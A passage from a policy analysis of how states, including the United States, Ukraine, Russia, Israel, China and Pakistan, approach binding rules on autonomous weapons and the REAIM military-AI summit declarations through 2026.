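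| Minimise unintended bias | Avoid models with ideological "tuning"; set benchmarks for objectivity |

Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the obstacles the strategy aims to remove. Hegseth's text is a little narrower. He rejected ideological tuning and any supplier's restriction on lawful military uses, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He did not repeal the directive on autonomous weapons, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. The strategy conflicts most clearly with the Declaration over uses and testing. It is hard to say what the well-defined use of a chatbot for three million people would be, or how anyone could rigorously test each new model for all of their jobs in a month.

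### Would binding limits cost civilian lives?

American officials say that a ban or new restrictions could do humanitarian harm by holding back more accurate weapons. In the 2024 submission they warn that armies would keep using older "dumb" weapons that are more dangerous to civilians. They also argue that taking control away from a person can carry out that person's intentions better. Their example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. But an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine suggests controls the weapon while exercising hardly any judgement. Bode and Watts made much the same observation about air defence crews, but concluded that stricter standards were necessary.

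Human Rights Watch (2025) answers that precision is of little use if the weapon picks the wrong target. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, often depends on small behavioural clues that a machine cannot interpret. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, because it requires a fresh judgement as circumstances change. The United States replies that the law places these duties on people, so the weapon does not have to make legal judgements. That argument works less well for a drone that searches for hours than for a gun that fires at a missile seconds after its crew switches it on, because the situation the drone's operators judged at launch may no longer exist.

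The precision argument also does not justify weaker rules on reliability. If autonomous weapons are more accurate, a requirement to show that they work as intended would favour them over the alternatives. The reported American role in deleting such requirements from the Geneva text is therefore hard to defend on humanitarian grounds.

The war in Gaza raises doubts about relying on the flexible American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Human Responsibility Retained*, by Mako and Al-Thani, cites reports that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target that Lavender suggested, although the system had an error rate of around 10 percent. Mako and Al-Thani acknowledge that American doctrine is different. A person also approved each strike, so the case counts equally against a treaty that required human approval without specifying how much time or information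 the person must have.

The United States argues that voluntary norms are practical because governments can apply them at once, without waiting for every objector to agree. The Declaration gained 54 endorsers in little over a year, while the expert group took far longer to agree on a definition. The strongest argument against voluntary norms is that the Declaration's work depended on one administration's enthusiasm and stopped when that administration left. A treaty can lose members too, but the governments that left the mine ban treaty had to give notice and defend the decision in public.

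Mako and Al-Thani also report an American argument that fixed standards would handicap forces facing adversaries without such limits. This is a good reason not to adopt a standard alone. Its strength as an argument against a treaty depends on how likely the adversary is to stay out or cheat, and it is plausible that Russia would.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

In 2023 the United States asked for more as its forces adopted more AI, the opposite of what would be expected if growing use had softened its position. It launched the Declaration in February, announced Replicator in August and was still recruiting endorsers the following spring. It had helped to block binding rules in 2021, before Replicator or GenAI.mil existed. Work on the Declaration stopped with the new administration, before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025.

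Plans to use AI, as well as existing use, could have shaped the US position. An administration that intended to give general-purpose AI to everyone might well have dropped a declaration that required well-defined uses. But those plans came from the same new leadership, so this explanation still depends on the change of administration. The new leaders probably wanted both faster adoption and fewer international commitments, in which case neither caused the other.

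The United States' long use of older weapons may better explain why it opposed a treaty in the first place. It argues that decades of using Aegis and similar systems "without legal controversy" confirm that the law permits them. Bode and Huelss describe a similar process, in which practice becomes a standard of what is acceptable. Comparing dates can't test this explanation, because the United States had these weapons and opposed a treaty throughout.

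The change of administration is a good explanation for the end of the Declaration process but a poor one for the opposition to a treaty, which lasted through Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second. Party alone does not explain the US position on voluntary rules either, since the second Trump administration lost interest in them but the first had not. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles on which the Declaration drew in February 2020, during Trump's first term, and the United States had joined the consensus on the eleven guiding principles in 2019.

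Most of the record fits a simpler description, in which the United States always resisted binding rules and changed only how hard it worked on voluntary ones. In Geneva, the second Trump administration still favoured guidelines and was prepared to spend five years on them. Those guidelines covered only autonomous weapons and offered an alternative to a treaty that most other states wanted. But the administration gave up a process that covered all military AI, including the software it was about to distribute to its whole staff.

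The events of 2026 fit this description least well. Le Poidevin reports that in September a senior diplomat told Reuters the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and two others said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. The hardening followed the January strategy, as the adoption argument would predict. But the approaching November conference could also explain it, because a government that had always opposed a treaty now had to stop one. One of the diplomats took the approaches to other countries as a sign that Washington wanted consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate had said in open session on 3 September that the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and was a robust enough basis for further work. A single anonymous assessment is weak evidence against that public statement, although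 the cuts that reportedly followed the next day support the diplomat's assessment.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic adds little to the case that adopting AI shaped the US position. Mako and Al-Thani discuss the dispute alongside the Geneva talks, but the link is their own and they quote no official who makes it. Hegseth had already ordered officials, in a strategy that does not mention the Geneva talks or a treaty, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In both the dispute and the talks, the Pentagon accepts the law as it stands and resists further limits, whether from a supplier or from other governments. The dispute did lead to one written commitment, a reference in the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI to the department's existing requirements for human control.

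A future administration could provide a better test of whether heavy use of AI ended American support for voluntary rules. If it kept GenAI.mil and the AI agents but revived the Declaration, heavy use would clearly not be the cause. If it was friendlier to international agreements but still did not revive the Declaration, the case that heavy use was the cause would be stronger than it is now.

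## What do Ukraine, Russia, Israel, China and other heavy users ask for?

Russia and Israel resisted new rules on autonomous weapons before they used AI widely in war, and they still resist them. Ukraine, whose use of AI grew very quickly, supports work on an international instrument as long as the wording fits the way it fights. China has called for a ban since 2018, but only on a class of weapons defined so narrowly that it includes almost none in service. Pakistan asked for a ban before it had used an armed drone in combat, and it still wants a treaty. None of these governments has clearly reversed its position because its own use of AI grew.

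### Ukraine

Ukraine, unlike the United States, had the same president before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and while its drone forces grew fastest.

At the start of the invasion, Ukraine's best-known armed drone was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, flown by a crew on the ground. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year, most of them small ones that a pilot steers by video. Russian jamming often cuts the video link shortly before impact, so Ukrainian companies added software that keeps the drone on its target. According to Project Ploughshares, people still chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could keep tracking and strike after losing contact.

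Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She reported that only about 10,000 of the roughly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had such guidance, so Ukraine did not yet depend on the software even though it was very valuable.

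Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons in the strict sense is less certain. Shortly before the November 2026 conference, Swissinfo reported that neither the UN nor the International Committee of the Red Cross could confirm that anyone had used them. Press reports of Ukrainian drones with AI do not rule out human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), however, cites Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where such weapons are now in use. The campaign may be counting drones that finish an attack on their own.

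That difference affects what Ukraine would lose under a treaty. The definition in the expert group's report of September 2026 leaves out weapons whose users determine the specific target. A Ukrainian pilot who picks out a tank and lets software fly the last few hundred metres has arguably determined the target, so a treaty with this definition might not cover the best-documented Ukrainian use. It would cover the "full autonomy" that Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was striving for. Fedorov, a leading advocate of that aim, became defence minister in January 2026, and his ministry has the most reason to protect it.

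Ukraine said little publicly about autonomous weapons before 2026. When the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) spoke about conventional weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 24 October 2025, it did not mention them, either to ask for a treaty or to warn against one that might restrict its drones. It expressed support for the CCW and for agreements on small arms and ammunition, but not for the mine ban, whose suspension Ukraine had announced three months earlier. Much of the speech concerned Russia's use of cluster munitions and the drones and missiles that Iran and North Korea had sent to Russia.

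Ukraine's delegation also aligned itself with the European Union's statement. Ukraine has been a candidate for EU membership since 2022, and candidates often align themselves with the EU at the UN. Its support for regulation may therefore partly reflect its wish to join the EU, which would probably have pushed it the same way even if it had no drones.

In August and September 2026, Ukraine called the detailed draft a solid basis but warned that human judgement and control "are not absolute". In November, The Guardian listed it with China and Iran among the states that had expressed some support at the review conference. "Some support" could mean support for a binding protocol, for a mandate to negotiate something, or only for further talks. Ukraine's votes do not settle which of these it wanted, because it did not vote against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023,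 2024 or October 2026, but a state can do that without supporting a treaty.

| Date | Ukraine's use | Ukraine's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Remotely flown armed drones | Not among the states that Kahn names as obstacles to negotiations |
| 2024 | About 10,000 drones with AI guidance | Does not vote against the General Assembly resolution |
| October 2025 | AI guidance in regular combat use | Supports the CCW; no mention of autonomous weapons |
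| August and September 2026 | Same, with full autonomy as an aim | Draft is a "solid basis"; control is not absolute |
| November 2026 | Same | "Some support", according to The Guardian |

The contrast with landmines helps explain why a country at war might back these talks. The mine ban restricted Ukraine immediately and did not restrict Russia, which had never joined. An instrument on autonomous weapons would restrict nobody before 2028, so Ukraine can support the talks without giving up anything during the present fighting. Russia would also have to accept the text of any strict rule before the CCW could adopt it, though it could still refuse to join.

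Ukraine's remarks on human control come closest in its record to showing that combat influenced its position. An army that loses radio contact during an attack has a practical reason to reject a standard requiring constant supervision. But Turkey made almost the same point about jamming without Ukraine's experience of the past four years, and any military lawyer could have made it in 2021. Without an earlier Ukrainian statement on the same wording, there is no way to tell whether Ukraine softened its position or had held the same one all along.

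The drafting in 2027 and 2028 should be more informative. Ukrainian drones that search for their own targets would fall under the current definition. If Ukraine fields them in large numbers and then asks for a wider exemption, that would be good evidence that using them had softened its position. If it still supports the definition after fielding them, that would be evidence against such an effect.

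### Russia

Russia's use of AI has grown during the same war. Its Lancet drones, which circle over an area and dive into a target, have destroyed many Ukrainian vehicles and guns, usually with an operator choosing the target. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, carried a commercial Nvidia computer and could find and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled, but it has had wrecked V2Us to examine, so its account of the hardware is probably more reliable than its account of how Russian crews use the drone.

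Russia's opposition to new rules predates these drones. In a working paper for the expert group's first session, in November 2017, it said that the main problem with discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples, and that rules for weapons that didn't yet exist would be premature. Two months earlier, President Putin had told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia may therefore have been protecting weapons it hoped to build, but its forces did not yet rely on any modern AI weapons.

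By 2026 Russia could no longer argue that the weapons did not exist, so it kept the same position but stressed their advantages. Like the American complaint about definitions, Russia's original argument was probably not the main reason for its position.

Russia also resists new rules on weapons that involve no AI. In the same preparatory session in September 2026, other states wanted the review conference to discuss the use of explosive weapons, such as artillery and bombs, in populated areas. Russia replied that existing law was sufficient and new norms unnecessary, according to the United Nations transcript. In its general statement the day before, also transcribed by the United Nations, Russia complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans on particular weapons. It said problems with conventional weapons should be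 solved purely through compliance with existing rules.

This suggests that AI matters less as an explanation, though it does not rule out self-interest. Russia has relied heavily on artillery and bombs against Ukrainian cities, so it could be resisting limits on all the weapons it uses. The adoption argument could be broadened to say that a state at war protects all of its methods. That would fit Russia's behaviour in 2026, but it fits less well with 2017, when Russia already took the same line on autonomous weapons while fighting on a much smaller scale in Syria.

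Russia and China have spent years promoting a treaty against weapons in space, where the United States has the most to lose, so Russia does not oppose treaties on principle. If it expected to fall behind in military AI, it would have a similar reason to seek limits on autonomous weapons. Perhaps it expects to do well enough with cheap drones, or doubts that anyone could check American compliance. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections supports the second possibility, because software is so hard to inspect without revealing everything else. Russia has not publicly given either reason for treating space weapons and autonomous weapons differently.

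Russia's growing use of AI has thus had no visible effect on its position on a treaty. It might have made the government less willing to compromise at the end, when it rejected the word "negotiate", but one would have expected that refusal from its 2017 paper anyway.

### Israel

Israel has used highly autonomous weapons for longer than most countries. Its Harpy drone, which entered service around 1990, flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar it finds. Israel exported it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, so several states in this section have owned an autonomous weapon for decades. Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, followed in 2011.

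The Israeli military described its fighting in Gaza in May 2021 as its first AI war, and it used AI targeting software on a much larger scale after October 2023. It has denied that Lavender, the best-known system, produces a list of people approved for attack, and describes it as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. The evidence that Israel used AI in combat is strong, because the dispute is about how much human judgement officers exercised rather than whether they used AI.

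A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender. It would probably cover Harpy, which chooses among whatever radars it finds, unless its users had specified a particular group of radars. It might also cover Iron Dome, although the proposal to restrict the treaty to "lethal" weapons, which Israel supported, could exclude a system that destroys rockets.

The clause on human review of AI-identified targets could still have affected Israel's use of Lavender. Israel had a clear interest in seeing the clause deleted in September, but nobody has publicly reported that Israel asked for the deletion. A government in this position can let larger powers object instead.

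In a brief statement the following week, Israel welcomed the consensus report and stressed that the outcome did not "prejudge the nature" of what states had agreed. It said it was ready to continue "the constructive discussion" under whatever mandate the parties chose. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names Israel among the opponents of binding rules in November. In his account of the final days, Løvold attributes the objections to Russia and the United States and does not mention Israel.

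The reasons Israel gives have changed little. In the first years of the Geneva talks, it argued that governments should keep an open mind about autonomous weapons because such weapons might be more precise and put fewer people at risk. It also argued that existing law was sufficient. Israel took this position before it used Lavender but long after it fielded Harpy. Decades of use could have helped form this view, as with the American Aegis and Phalanx systems, and there is no Israeli position from before Harpy to compare it with.

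Israel moved from abstaining in 2024 to voting no in 2026 after its largest use of AI in combat, so the timing fits the argument that use softens a state's position. However, the 2026 resolution was more demanding than the earlier one. The United States, which Israel often votes with, also supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the 2026 one. The same war that increased Israel's use of AI also left it more isolated at the UN, so it had less to lose by joining a group of five. All of these influences favored a no vote, and the vote alone isn't enough to tell how much each one mattered.

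### China

China displayed a range of uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, though some may not be in regular service yet. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how its forces would use them. China therefore counts as a state that develops and fields such weapons but is not confirmed to have used them in combat.

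At the CCW review conference in 2016, China supported a protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one against blinding lasers. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should cover only their use, which would leave states free to develop, make and stockpile them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol also banned only the use of poison gas, and several of its parties built up large stocks.

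China also defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics in a position paper for the same session. Most existing systems lack at least one of them.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's paper | A system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough payload to kill | Lavender, which recommends targets |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | A Ukrainian drone whose pilot picks the target |
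| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it after it starts | Phalanx, whose crew can abort |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Harpy, which looks for radars |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | Phalanx, which follows fixed rules |

Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, because it would attack anyone, could not be recalled and would change in unexpected ways. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China wrote in the paper that the characteristics should "include but not be limited to" these five, so it may not have meant them as a strict test.

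In December 2021 China published a paper on military AI in general, asking governments, especially those of major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through it. In July 2022 it kept its narrow category of autonomous weapons with the five characteristics, which it called "unacceptable", and added a category of "acceptable" ones. These may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time and they comply with humanitarian law. China wanted a binding ban on the unacceptable kind once conditions were ripe.

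In September 2026 China told the other parties that it favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies". It hoped states would negotiate a "mutually acceptable mandate for next step work" at the review conference. However, it did not ask for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Austria and Brazil requested in the same session.

Some observers see China's proposal as sincere restraint. The Communist Party insists on firm control over its armed forces and has good reason to dislike weapons that nobody can stop. China has also supported a binding rule of some kind for a decade, while rapidly modernising its military. But it has done little to bring about the treaty it says it wants. It abstained when the General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, and it was not among the seven states behind the one-year plan for a protocol in 2026.

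A less generous reading is that China designed the ban to exempt its own weapons. This reading fits the text best, because hardly any Chinese system would meet the five conditions. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, noticed that China's air force announced details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the same day that Chinese diplomats proposed the ban. Because the ban covered only use, that work could have continued even if the swarms had met every condition.

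Others see China's position as an attempt to put pressure on the United States. China could present itself as the responsible power while Washington refused a treaty, and its 2021 appeal against seeking absolute advantage was clearly aimed at the leading military power. But American weapons would escape the five conditions as easily as Chinese ones, so a treaty on China's terms would not slow the Pentagon down. China would gain mainly in reputation, and only as long as the United States kept refusing.

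The exemption and the reputational benefit are compatible, and together they explain the record better than sincere restraint alone. One fact against this explanation is that in September 2026 China joined the consensus on a much broader definition than its own, which does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate, unstoppable or capable of learning. This concession was small, because the report containing the definition is not binding and the definition has its own exemption for specific groups of targets. If China accepted the same definition in a binding protocol, the argument that it only wants to protect its own weapons would be much weaker.

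China's request has weakened somewhat on timing. In 2018 it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol, but by 2022 it wanted to wait for the right conditions. Its forces were adopting more AI in those years, so the change is what we would expect if use softened its position. Worsening relations with the United States could also explain it. The American controls on advanced chips would have strengthened any suspicion that international rules could be used to hold China back, but they came in October 2022, after the July paper.

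### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals, and both are buying more drones, but they ask for nearly opposite things. In their four-day conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harop drones, a successor to the Harpy that keeps an operator involved. India says Pakistan sent several hundred drones across the border, some of them Turkish.

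In May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It first used its own armed drone, the Burraq, in September 2015, killing militants near the Afghan border. People fly the Burraq remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it. Pakistan has since bought larger armed drones from China and Turkey, and its air force opened a centre for AI in 2020.

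Despite this, Pakistan kept asking for a treaty. In 2023 it proposed a legal instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This was weaker than the complete ban it had asked for in 2013, but by 2023 most supporters of a treaty had moved to the two-tier approach, including some with hardly any drones. In 2026 Pakistan joined the group of states that found the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and it criticised the exemption for groups of targets. Løvold reports that at the review conference it spoke of "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

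India has been sceptical for most of the talks. An Indian diplomat chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, but India was among the states that blocked negotiations in 2021. In July 2022 its defence ministry presented 75 AI products for the armed forces, from surveillance tools to autonomous vehicles. In 2023 it was one of the few states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

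The Indian delegation gave a fuller explanation in September 2026. It said that countries "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not hold back legitimate research and development. It wanted the expert group to continue deliberating without being rushed, and to share experience of how states had carried out the principles they had already agreed on. It also warned against parallel sets of rules in other forums.

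India's voting has become less hostile as its use of AI has grown, and it did not vote no in 2024 or in October 2026. This does not show that India has become friendlier to a treaty. Its objection in 2023 was partly to the forum, and the 2026 resolution sent the matter back to the CCW, where India has always wanted it and has a veto. The change in its votes is therefore not clear evidence against the adoption argument, which predicts more hostility as use grows.

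India and Pakistan take different positions more because of what each would gain from limits than because of how much AI each uses. India spends roughly eight times as much on its armed forces as Pakistan and has a far larger technology industry, so a rule that limited both equally would take more from India in the long run. India also has to consider China, a stronger rival that might not comply. This agrees with Risse's finding about lesser powers with a major-power rival.

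Pakistan's record on nuclear weapons supports the same explanation. Since 2009 it has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, because the treaty would leave India with a larger stock. Pakistan supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrain India's future advantage, but opposes the nuclear treaty, which would preserve an advantage India already has. If it were acting from a general belief in disarmament, it should have supported both.

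### Turkey, South Korea and Iran

Turkish forces and companies have more practical experience with armed drones than those of almost any other NATO member. They used the TB2 in Syria and exported it to dozens of countries, and Turkey also makes the Kargu-2. Turkey abstained in the 2023 General Assembly vote. In September 2026 it asked for looser wording on control and a guarantee that nobody would have to share source code, which is among the clearest examples of a state defending its own industry. But it did not join the five opponents in the October vote, and it is not clear that it ever asked for stricter rules than it does now, so its exports could explain its requests without having changed them.

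In 2010 South Korea tested an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, on its border with North Korea. The robot could detect people automatically, but a soldier decided whether to fire. In 2023 South Korea and several other American allies backed the American text on applying existing law. In September 2026 it called for "bringing all major states into the process" and spoke of future "discussions", but did not ask for a treaty. South Korea depends on American protection and faces a heavily armed neighbour, so it would have reasons to take these positions even without a robotics industry.

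Iran has sent large numbers of Shahed-136 attack drones to Russia. The basic model flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva. Iran abstained in the 2023 vote, but The Guardian reported that it expressed some support in November 2026, which suggests it is now asking for limits slightly more strongly. It might want limits because military AI has been used against it. Stop Killer Robots refers to reports linking military AI in American operations in Iran to serious harm to civilians.

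Iran also gives up little by supporting a new instrument. It has not joined the CCW, and the United Nations (2025) record of the parties at that year's meeting includes the other eight states discussed here but not Iran. Iran cannot veto an instrument, and a new protocol would not bind it unless it chose to join. Its support or silence is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept for its own drones.

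### The nine states compared

The ratings in the last column are for confidence in the direction of change, not in the state's current position. India's and Israel's ratings are low because the resolutions they voted on differed from year to year.

| State | Level of adoption | Position on a binding instrument, late 2026 | Direction of change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Regular combat use of AI guidance; use of fully autonomous weapons unconfirmed | Some support; legal form unclear | Not established; may have softened on human control | Low |
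| Russia | Combat use of AI-assisted drones; autonomous target selection reported by Ukraine | Opposes | None since 2017 | High |
| Israel | Long use of autonomous weapons; combat use of AI targeting | Opposes | Possibly softened after 2024 | Low |
| China | Development and fielding; no confirmed combat use | Supports a narrow ban when conditions allow | Softened somewhat on timing since 2018 | Medium |
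| India | Fielding; combat use of attack drones with an operator | Prefers further deliberation | Less hostile votes, but no clear change on a treaty | Low |
| Pakistan | Combat use of remotely flown drones; AI in development | Supports | Softened from a full ban to two tiers; unchanged on legal form | Medium |
| Turkey | Fielding and export; autonomous combat use alleged | Uncommitted; wants looser wording | Not established | Low |
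| South Korea | Fielding and trials | Prefers continued talks that include the major powers | No clear change since 2023 | Medium |
| Iran | Combat use and export of pre-programmed drones | Some support, from outside the CCW | Possibly sharpened since 2023 | Low |

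## Who signs the declarations of the military AI summits?

Ukraine, Pakistan, Turkey and South Korea endorsed the declaration of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. The United States and China, which had both endorsed the first summit's declaration, did not. Heavy users of military AI were therefore among both the endorsers and the non-endorsers, as were states that hardly use it. None of the three REAIM texts is legally binding, so states risk little by signing, but the texts contain different provisions, and several states signed one and not another.

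### From recognising risks to keeping records

The 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague produced the Call to Action, which a government could endorse in full without changing anything it did. Most of its 25 points ask governments to recognise, acknowledge or discuss something. It also invites states to write national strategies and principles for military AI, which is the closest it comes to setting a task. It warns that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

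The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), which followed in Seoul, was more specific about dangers such as an arms race or a lower threshold for conflict. It called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also called for keeping harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", which would suit states already ahead. It said that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development. On testing and national oversight, it committed governments only to further discussion.

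In 2026 REAIM issued the Pathways to Action, which finally gave defence ministries a list of things to do.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans stay responsible and accountable | Measures for human judgement and control over the use of force | Software should support human judgement; the degree of involvement depends on context |
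| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control | Nothing |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Nothing | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct them |
| Records and responsible officials | Nothing specific | Clear accountability frameworks, for discussion | Audit trails, incident reporting, a national focal point |
| Dealings between states | Exchange good practice | Develop confidence-building measures | Share review methods; explore visits; consider crisis communication |

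The requests became more concrete on procedure, but the nuclear clause and the reference to human control over the use of force disappeared. Much of the new detail is also optional, since states are asked only to "consider" or "encourage" many of the steps, or to take them where national security allows.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compares the Pathways with the advice of a commission that the first summit set up. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025, and the Pathways took up two. The three it left out were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

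### The counts

| Text | Date of count | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | 12 September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026, at the close | 35 | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | 26 February 2026 | 40 | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | Undated list | 45 | No | No |

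Javadi and Onderco (2024) give the 2023 figure in *What does global military AI governance need?* and say that the list did not stay open after the summit. Press reports at the time gave a figure of more than 60. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the 2024 figure, two days after the Seoul summit ended. The longest list for 2026 is in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Even with the late additions, the Pathways has 16 fewer endorsers than the Blueprint.

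France and Britain endorsed the first and third summit texts. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the 2023 endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

China's main objection in 2024 was to the Blueprint's nuclear clause, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Xi's agreement with Biden two months later suggests China was not rejecting human control in principle. The Blueprint went further than that agreement because it also covered actions that "inform" a nuclear decision, which could include early warning and intelligence analysis.

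The 2026 text dropped the clause, but China still did not endorse it, so China must have had some other objection by then. Perhaps it objected to the summits as a forum. In 2023 it had recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In June 2026 it attended informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva and supported setting up a new UN process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

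Rivalry with Washington may also have influenced China's decisions. Javadi and Onderco think the 2023 text avoided mentioning the American Political Declaration partly to keep China's support. The Blueprint mentioned the Declaration but the Pathways did not, so such a mention cannot explain China's latest decision.

The United States endorsed two texts under Biden and declined the third under Trump. In October 2025 it had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. It then stayed away from the Geneva exchanges. Its refusal in A Coruña fits this general retreat and is weak evidence of which of the Pathways' requests it disliked.

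Israel attended the 2023 summit but did not sign its Call to Action, according to TechSpot. The document committed its signatories to almost nothing, so the burden of complying can hardly have been the reason. In Geneva in June 2026, Russia, which the organisers had not invited, called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. This complaint concerns who wrote the texts and does not show which provisions Russia would accept.

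### Users on both sides

Six of the twelve military users of AI discussed most in the earlier sections signed the 2026 declaration: Ukraine, Turkey, Pakistan, South Korea, France and Britain. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and Iran did not. Twelve hand-picked states are not enough to estimate how likely military users in general are to sign, but they are enough to reject the claim that heavy users generally avoid these declarations to protect their weapons.

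Ukraine fits the claim worst, because its support for the summit declarations grew along with its use of AI. It did not attend the first summit in 2023. It endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 while it was bringing in AI-enabled drones, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, and it endorsed the more detailed Pathways in 2026. But missing a summit in the middle of an invasion is weak evidence of opposition, so Ukraine may not have changed its mind.

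Many states with little military AI did not sign either. The 2026 summit in A Coruña drew 85 states, and 45 have endorsed its text, so at least 40 attended without endorsing it. At most five of those are the heavy users named above, since Russia was not invited, which leaves at least 35 other states.

Some of the states missing from the Spanish list want stronger rules than the Pathways contains. Three of the seven states behind the one-year plan for a treaty on autonomous weapons, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, are not on the list. The other four endorsed the Pathways.

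Geography and involvement in the summits predict endorsement better than use of AI does. Of the 45 endorsers, 31 are in Europe, counting Turkey and the Caucasus, and 24 of NATO's 32 members are on the list. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the summits, all signed. France and Kenya also signed, and both helped to run regional consultations in 2025, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. South Korea helped to found the summits, so rejecting the result would have been strange, however much AI its army used.

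### Reasons for holding back in 2026

States have given no official reasons for endorsing the Pathways or declining to, as Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) points out. The available explanations come from delegates, advisers and commentators.

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number of endorsers fell just as the text became more detailed, which is consistent with her account. The unease may have had more to do with capacity than with protecting weapons, because a state worried about its weapons could have signed and relied on the text's many qualifications, as Ukraine, France and Britain were free to do. A small defence ministry with few lawyers and engineers has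 no autonomous weapons to protect, but it might still hesitate to promise legal reviews, audit trails and a training programme that it cannot provide.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that governments unsure of their relations with the great powers find it hard to sign principles that those powers might oppose.

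Changes in which European Union members signed partly test whether alliance tension explains the absences. In 2023 every EU member except Austria and Ireland endorsed the Call to Action, as did the United States. In 2026 Austria and Ireland signed, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia did not. The Baltic states and Poland depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so they had good reason not to sign something Washington had declined. However, Finland and Romania, which also have reason to fear Russia, signed, as did Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection. Alliance tension plausibly explains a handful of European absences, but it explains much less about the dozens of governments outside the alliance.

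The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, offered a third explanation. He said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In his account, governments wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while Russia and China were "moving very fast". However, the Pathways does not call for any state to give up a weapon, and its advice on training and testing might make a state's systems work better. Ukraine signed even though it is fighting Russia. Brekelmans concluded that developing AI and working on its responsible use "go hand-in-hand", and the Netherlands endorsed the text.

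Governments may also have grown tired of the format, though more of signing texts than of attending meetings. The third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum in the meantime. By then states already had two declarations to put into practice. Attendance fell only from just over 90 states in Seoul to 85 in A Coruña, but the share of attending states that had endorsed the text by the end or shortly afterwards fell from about two-thirds to 41%.

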